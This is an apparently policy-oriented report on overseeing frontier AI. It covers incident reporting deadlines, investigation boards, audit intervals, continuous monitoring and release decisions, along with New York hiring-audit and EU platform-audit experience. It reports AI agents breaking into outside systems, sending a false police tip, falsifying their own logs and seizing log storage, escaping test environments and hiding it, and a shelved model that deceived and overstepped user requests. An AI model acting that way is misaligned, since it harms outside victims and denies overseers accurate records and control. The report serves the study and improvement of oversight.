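Other organisations waited longer than Hugging Face to learn what had happened to them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

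In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also reported a testing incident.

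An American airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and after certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. The rules for AI allow more time and mostly apply to worse events.

| Rule | What people must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately, with a written report on an accident within 10 days |
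| EU aviation | A long list of safety events | 72 hours after learning of the event |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU code of practice for AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after learning of one, depending on the harm |

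California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases where someone has been killed or injured, or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under that exception, but the false police tip almost certainly would not. The law therefore leaves out most of the near misses developers could learn from. It does let members of the public report incidents to the same state office, which could help when the victim notices first.

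The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice adds the deadlines in the table, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act exempts much research and testing done before a product goes on sale, so a company could argue that it did not have to report an attack by an unreleased model.

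The annual audit under Illinois's SB 315 could also help, because an auditor who searched a sample of a developer's logs might find incidents that the developer had missed or failed to report.

A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much at Hugging Face, because OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done and then disclosed it within a day. Airlines, by contrast, are almost certain to notice when they lose an aircraft. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one and may even prefer not to look for incidents. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting minimum standards for monitoring and requiring companies to report when an incident began as well as when they found it.

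### Proposals for an investigation board

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts who served part-time. In its best-known report, published in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese break-in to the email accounts of senior American officials, and criticised the company's security culture. The board had no power to compel evidence and existed only by executive action. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies.

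DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that members of Congress from both parties had proposed a new board to cover AI as well as cybersecurity (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Creating the board by law would make it harder to abolish. But if its members again worked part-time for companies that might come under investigation, it would be like having the NTSB's parties without the NTSB's own staff to write the analysis.

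Other proposals would do less. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a House bill from June that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models. These reports would give a board information, but the bill would not create a board. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes a group of 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, who plan to bring developers and independent experts together to brief lawmakers after incidents, though the briefings would depend on what the developers choose to say.

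In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. Scheduled audits would not replace investigations, however, because evidence of an incident can disappear within days.

For now, groups such as METR investigate AI incidents. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for this work, which is enough to pay for several inquiries like the one at OpenAI. But it has no right to enter a company that does not want it there. A public board could have that right, even with a small staff. It could borrow experts from METR and the developer but decide the scope of the investigation itself, as the NTSB does.

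### Can investigators reconstruct what an AI did?

In some ways, AI investigators have better evidence than the NTSB. A cockpit recorder captures what pilots say, while an AI agent's logs can include its written reasoning and every action it took. The investigators at OpenAI received about 1,300 such transcripts and could follow an individual agent's decision to join the attack, although a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acted.

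Investigators can also put an AI model back in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, which is impossible with a pilot who died in a crash. OpenAI lost much of this advantage when it shut down the main model. The company had a security reason for restricting access, but a rule could require developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let investigators run it under secure conditions.

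The weaknesses of AI logs are partly technical. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no recorded times, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened. The investigators thought their records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the agents' main communication channel.

A worse problem is that an agent may interfere with the record. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, the agents had gained control of the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages significantly but could not rule it out. Airlines solved a simpler version of this problem by putting recorders in sealed boxes. Developers would need to send a copy of every log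 to a system that their agents cannot reach.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using a model from another company and checking a random sample by hand would be an obvious improvement.

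### Would the lessons apply to other models?

When investigators find a fault in one Boeing 737, airlines can fix the same fault in thousands of others. AI developers train their models differently from one another and replace them within months, so an explanation of one model's behaviour may be out of date before the report appears. This is the best argument against spending a year on an investigation, as the NTSB often does.

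But some causes lie outside the model. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the tests, and other developers could check whether their own monitoring would alert staff. The test also included tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Forlini reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22 percent of tasks. A developer could remove impossible tasks from its tests, whatever model it uses.

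Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents had broken out of test environments and tried to hide what they had done. This suggests that some causes are common to these developers, perhaps because they all reward models for completing difficult tasks. Collecting short reports from every company might therefore reveal more than one very thorough investigation. The TWA crash shows the danger of a company sharing a warning only with its own staff.

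### Reporting without immunity

AI companies have reported many incidents without any promise of immunity. Some had little choice. For example, Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the companies have kept to themselves. As more incidents lead to lawsuits and official inquiries, lawyers will probably advise the companies to say less.

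Complete immunity would be a mistake, because companies could use a report to escape the consequences of carelessness. Aviation's immunity is much narrower. It protects only individuals, and only from the regulator's penalties. Under a separate FAA scheme, airlines can avoid a fine if they promptly disclose a violation and fix it. An AI law could likewise waive penalties for near misses that a company reports quickly, while leaving victims free to sue over actual harm.

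Individual employees may need protection more than their employers do. An engineer who notices that an agent has evaded its monitoring could lose their job for telling outsiders. NASA can keep a pilot's report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report with the names removed might still identify one team. Whoever receives the reports would have to keep many details secret and publish only the general lesson, perhaps after combining several reports.

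Near-miss reports should go to an agency with no power to punish developers, rather than to the regulator. This would be closer to NASA's role in aviation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has suitable technical staff, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which would set safety requirements under the FRONTIER Act. The receiving agency would also need the right to a written reply when it warned a regulator about a hazard. The FAA might have paid more attention to the Washington controllers' concerns about helicopters if it had been required to reply to them in writing.

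## How often to check a product that keeps changing

OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, within about two weeks of METR and Redwood Research publishing their findings on the Hugging Face attack. A developer may also replace a model before auditors finish a routine examination of it. Accountants and aviation regulators also check things that change, and both combine slow, thorough checks with much faster ones.

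### Clocks in finance and aviation

A listed American company gets one full audit a year. The largest companies must file their audited accounts within 60 days of the end of the financial year, and the smallest within 90. They also file quarterly accounts, which the auditor reviews by questioning managers and looking for odd figures, but does little testing of the underlying records. A company has four business days to report major events such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor, or a discovery that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts.

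An annual audit works in finance because last year's sales do not change while the auditor checks them. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so the FAA approves it once and then focuses on changes to it. The FAA classes a change as minor if the change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects flight safety. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can usually approve a minor change itself, sometimes within days, under procedures the FAA has accepted.

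Major changes need the FAA's approval, and the largest lead to an amended type certificate. The manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again. The FAA took about five years to approve the 737 MAX as an amendment, compared with about eight for the all-new 787. Manufacturers prefer an amendment, partly because the unchanged parts of the design can often meet older rules. That gives them a reason to play down changes, as Boeing's staff did when they agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

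When an aircraft already in service turns out to be unsafe, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. A routine directive takes many months because the FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments. Emergency directives are much faster. The FAA issued one of these nine days after the Lion Air crash and another, which grounded 171 aircraft, the day after the door plug blew out in 2024. Some directives deal with faults that would take a very long test to find. In 2015 the FAA told airlines to switch off the 787's electrical power periodically, because a software counter would overflow after 248 days of continuous running and could cut off all the power.

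### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

The table gives the main releases from two developers in 2026.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April | | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations |
| June | GPT-5.6, for selected partners (26 June) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Claude Fable 5.2, by the middle of the month |

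The table leaves out several models, including Claude Fable 5.1. Even with those gaps, it shows OpenAI releasing a new flagship about ten weeks after GPT-5.6 and another about ten weeks later. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. An equally long audit that began when GPT-6 Astra came out would have ended at about the time the model's successor appeared.

Developers also change their products without releasing a new model. A chatbot follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer can rewrite in minutes. In May 2025 somebody at xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update made the model flatter users, although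 OpenAI's own tests had looked good.

A small change can have a large effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, rewording GPT-6 Astra's instructions almost stopped it from attacking outside software projects. That rewording would be a major change by the FAA's definition, although it didn't alter the model. Giving a model a new tool or relaxing one of its safeguards could matter just as much.

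Customers who build products on a model have little control over any of this. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. They also note that EU law is unclear about when a company that modifies another developer's model takes on legal duties of its own. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which would cover heavy retraining but not a new prompt or tool.

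Classifying changes by their effect would be better. A developer could run the same few thousand tests before and after each change, and treat the change as major if the results moved by more than an agreed margin. Outside auditors should choose some of the tests and keep them secret, because otherwise the developer could tune its changes to pass.

### How much models improve between audits

METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If it doubles every *d* months, then in *t* months it grows by a factor of:

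2 to the power (*t* ÷ *d*)

For an annual audit, this is 2^(12 ÷ 3.6), or about 10. The table compares the November estimate with two slower ones from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Doubling time | Growth between quarterly audits | Between half-yearly audits | Between annual audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November estimate) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
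| 196 days (models since 2019) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November. If the trend continues, an auditor who returns after a year will find models that can manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The growth will probably not be smooth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could manage about 12. The length of task that models can manage could therefore double between quarterly audits.

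The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10 percent error in the November figure would put annual growth between about 8 and 13 times. The choice of models and tasks matters more. METR's January analysis gave a doubling time of 89 days when it counted only models released since 2024.

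The same multiple of task length can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship was more regular above 30 minutes, so this problem matters less for current models.

A more serious objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, tenfold growth a year is too high an estimate for ordinary office work. It may still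 be a fair guide for hacking, which, like many of METR's tasks, has clear goals and results that a computer can check.

Task length doesn't measure risk, because a model might spend a week on harmless bookkeeping, while a short answer about a virus could be dangerous. Risk also depends on who has access, what safeguards are running and how the model behaves. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but falsified data far less often in Apollo Research's test. The doubling time is more useful for judging how long it will stay true that a model cannot do something. On METR's trend, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about two months.

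### Intervals in laws and certificates

Lawmakers have mostly chosen intervals used in finance. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 would have required two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reduces this to one a year.

| Scheme | Who does the checking | Interval |
|---|---|---|
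| Illinois's SB 315 | An outside auditor | A year |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | A licensed outside organisation | Six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An outside auditor; for the very largest, also a licensed organisation | A year; continuing for the very largest |
| EU code of practice | Mainly the developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Six months at most for its most capable models |
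| AIUC-1 certificate | An outside tester | Three months between technical tests |

The EU code is more flexible than it looks in the table. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. It must also decide in advance when during a model's development it will run lighter tests.

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company. Desai describes a new service that pairs it with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over matters such as security. Accountants examine the organisation, and technical testers check the agents every quarter. The service is for businesses that sell or use agents, so it would not cover all the risks of a frontier developer, but checking the organisation and its agents on different schedules seems right.

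Auditing more often helps less if each audit is slow. Suppose a developer introduces a fault at a random time, and an audit finds only faults that are present when it begins. If audits are annual and take eleven weeks each, the fault would go unreported for about eight and a half months on average, with six months spent waiting for the next audit and two and a half on the audit itself. Quarterly audits of the same length would reduce the average to about four months, but OpenAI would probably have replaced the model by then.

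Frequent audits would also need many more auditors. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He added that a million documents are no more use to auditors than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. Auditing the six signatories of the White House accord every quarter would mean 24 audits a year, and very few teams could do even one.

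### Audits that start when something changes

Brundage and colleagues recommend different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change daily, such as a system's settings and how it responds.

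They also want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, so that the finding expires automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model is unlikely to attack other systems as long as it has no internet access and a particular monitor is running. If the developer connected the model to the internet, the finding would expire that day. The nearest equivalent in finance is the four-day deadline for telling investors not to rely on earlier accounts. That rule depends on the company admitting the problem, and expiring findings would have the same weakness unless the auditor could see the model's settings directly.

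Audits can also start when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic's October 2024 safety framework called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or had gained six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Unlike a fixed date, a trigger like this adjusts to the pace of progress. But somebody has to measure the ability, and competent people can disagree widely about that measurement, as they did with Anthropic's warning threshold for faster AI research.

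A company that sets its own audit trigger can also change it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might meet the "critical" threshold for hacking in the company's own framework. OpenAI paused work on the model. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company also began rewriting the framework because it thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Astra was on sale within about a month. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so it probably did need revising, but the middle of a decision about a particular model is a bad time to revise it. An auditor should at least have to report what the old rule would have required. A maximum interval between audits would also help, because it would apply even if the company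 said that nothing had triggered one.

### Continuous monitoring and its cost

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what continuous monitoring involves. Constantin describes small programs that read the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word). They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible about a week after the attack peaked, so even a much slower alert would have been a big improvement.

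The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing a model needs. For a training run that used $500 million of computing, monitoring would add $100 million, about a hundred times the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. Developers with less money or less concern about safety might not pay for monitoring on this scale unless a rule required it.

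OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule could allow the same mistake. It requires monitoring during reinforcement learning only for models at least as capable as Sol, and OpenAI has to judge a model's capability before it has finished training it. Applying the rule to any model that can run code or reach a network would be safer.

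This kind of monitoring is an internal control, so an outside auditor would still need to check that it works. The auditor could stage some bad behaviour without warning, time the alert and see whether anyone acted on it. This would take hours instead of weeks, so an auditor could do it every month.

### Models in use before release

Rules that take effect at launch don't cover the period when only the developer's staff are using a product. According to Constantin, OpenAI had been monitoring every use of Astra with tools since 7 August, so staff were using the model for weeks before its release in September. Staff may give a new model access to code, computers and confidential data that no customer would give it. The Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model, showed that outsiders can be harmed before launch, when delaying the release would not protect them.

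In aviation, a prototype needs an experimental certificate before its first flight, and the FAA can limit where it flies and who may be on board. The manufacturer has to keep the danger away from the public during testing, but it does not have to prove that the aircraft meets every safety rule, since the flights are partly for finding that out.

An AI version could require a developer to show that its containment works before a new model gets access to the internet or the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, already separates three stages: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the models, and added protection against misuse when customers do. An outside check between the first and second stages would come before most of the danger. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so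 the check should apply to the kind of access they grant and not to every version.

California's SB 53 has a weaker rule. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This gives officials a regular reason to ask about unreleased models, but developers write the summaries themselves and no auditor has to check them.

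### Who can stop a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, and the new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). It showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful in a long task, but it can make a model less likely to stop.

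OpenAI made the decision itself after its own researchers raised concerns, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety. But the announcement came the day before the heads of AI companies met President Trump to sign the White House accord, when OpenAI had a strong reason to look responsible. Outsiders also cannot tell how many other models fell slightly short and went on sale anyway.

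A few others could have stopped the release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can delay a model. The federal government has no formal power of approval, but *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. The embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic can only report what they find. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would usually come at the wrong time to affect a particular launch.

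The delay to customers was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between about two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. To decide whether such a delay is worthwhile, let *c* be the cost of each week, including the benefits that users miss, and *w* the number of weeks. Let *H* be the harm from a disaster and *r* the amount by which the extra time reduces its probability. The delay is worthwhile if:

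*r* × *H* > *c* × *w*

Suppose a seven-week delay costs $100 million a week, or $700 million in total. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the probability of a disaster that does $100 billion of harm by more than 0.7 percentage points. For a disaster that does $1 billion of harm, the minimum property damage in California's definition of a catastrophe, the reduction would have to be more than 70 points. A long delay therefore makes sense only when the possible harm is very large or the evidence of a fault is strong, and GPT-6.1 Astra's deception was fairly strong evidence.

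The developer pays most of the cost of a delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so developers will probably delay too rarely. Competition makes this worse. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that agreement might be hard to reach. A delay costs a company less when it could not serve many more customers anyway, and OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

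A regulator would have the opposite bias, because people would blame it for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost to a delay. A delay can even make people less safe if the new model is safer than the one they keep using. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in several safety tests, and an extra three months of checks would have left customers with the older model for longer.

One compromise would let an auditor who finds a serious fault delay a release for two weeks. The developer's independent board committee would then have to get the fault fixed or explain in writing to a regulator why the release was going ahead. The regulator would need an emergency power to withdraw a model, under published criteria, in case the explanation turned out to be wrong.

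## What happened when audits were imposed on hiring software and online platforms

Compulsory audits of frontier developers are too new to have a track record, but governments have already required outside audits of other algorithms. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Few New York employers published an audit, while nearly all the platforms did, though their auditors often avoided the hardest questions.

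### What a New York bias audit computes

Many employers use software to score job applications or decide which ones a recruiter will see. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

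The main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is:

(40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

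Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with it by publishing a ratio far below 0.8 without changing anything, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The calculation requires each applicant's sex and race, which many applicants do not state. Suppose 20 more people applied in the example without giving their sex. If they were all women, the women's ratio would fall to 0.67 if the tool rejected them all and rise to 1 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That figure is an extreme case, and it fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the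 same mix of sexes and races as the others.

The city also lets auditors combine data from different jobs and employers, which can hide bias completely. The table shows an invented example.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance jobs | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

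A Stanford study of 4 million applications screened by one vendor found that 26 percent of Black applicants had applied for a position where the tool broke the four-fifths rule against their group (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The researchers found this by looking at each position separately, because averages across all positions had concealed it.

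### Who decides whether the law applies

A bias auditor in New York City needs no licence but may not have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city lets auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The results vary accordingly. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54 percent of audits reported at least one impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition. When too little real data exists, auditors may use test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit revealed nothing about the tool.

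A bigger weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent lower-paid work. At the time, 124 of the employers had no openings in New York, but only 14 of the other 267 had posted an audit.

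The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell why an audit is missing. The employer might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers could not check this.

Some employers probably hid bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit could make financial sense, because the fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer more. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

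Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers evidently do publish unflattering results. The two findings are less contradictory than they look, because the reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, and a small share of low ratios could still appear in many reports.

The law has changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants depends on whether human recruiters are less biased than the software, which the audits do not measure.

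### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know enough about a hiring tool to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

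The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that many employers were breaking the law. The second reason is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence.

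### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify, so companies have much less room than New York employers to exempt themselves. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, but it cannot choose one that sold it related consulting services in the previous year.

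European Commission rules require auditors to provide reasonable assurance, the same level as in a financial audit. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
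|---|---|---|
| Services in the analysis | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |

*From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, gives a higher count of 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round, probably because it includes two that gave no overall opinion. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so the article is partly about the firm's own work.

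Auditors were willing to criticise their clients when a duty was specific. In the second round, 43 percent of reports reached a negative conclusion on the platform's duty to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can test compliance with this duty by reading a sample of the platform's replies.

They were much more lenient on the duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the Act, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors checked only whether the platform had a documented process and consistent paperwork. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least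 three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, instead of saying whether a particular feature should have been assessed. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also describes auditors as reluctant to interpret the law.

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They belong to an industry group that advised auditors that, in many cases, they should withhold a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. As a result, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on systemic risk in the first round. The group argued that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. The Commission may not need these conclusions much because it can gather its own evidence,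 but its investigations take years and the public learns little in the meantime.

### How X replaced a critical auditor

The consulting firm FTI, which audited X in the first round, did not follow the group's advice and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed the risks from its recommendation system or its advertising. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it.

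A platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations in writing and explain any it rejects. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Only two of the 19 services changed auditors between the first two rounds, and X's choice of a firm likely to withhold its opinion looks deliberate. Changing auditors can still be healthy, and some audit rules require it.

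In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. It had opened the investigation in 2023, before any audit reports existed, so the audits cannot have prompted it. KPMG counted 15 investigations under the Act by January 2026. These followed the Commission's own requests for information. One had ended in a fine and two in binding commitments.

The fall in negative conclusions between the two rounds is hard to interpret. Some of the improvement seems real. Several platforms added contact points and languages partway through the audit year, and auditors no longer reached negative conclusions about recommendation systems. But FTI's criticisms of X disappeared partly because X changed auditors, and negative conclusions about complaints and appeals became more common.

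Differences between auditors may also affect the results. In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion, but in the second it had the highest share of negative conclusions. The only fully positive report went to Stripchat, a pornography site. Wikipedia probably did not get that much worse in a year, so its auditor's strictness probably explains at least some of the change.

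### Power's argument that auditing is a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British institutions, including hospitals and universities, without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then produces whatever records and procedures an auditor can check. At worst, Power thought, the audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders without giving them any control, and the work continues unchanged.

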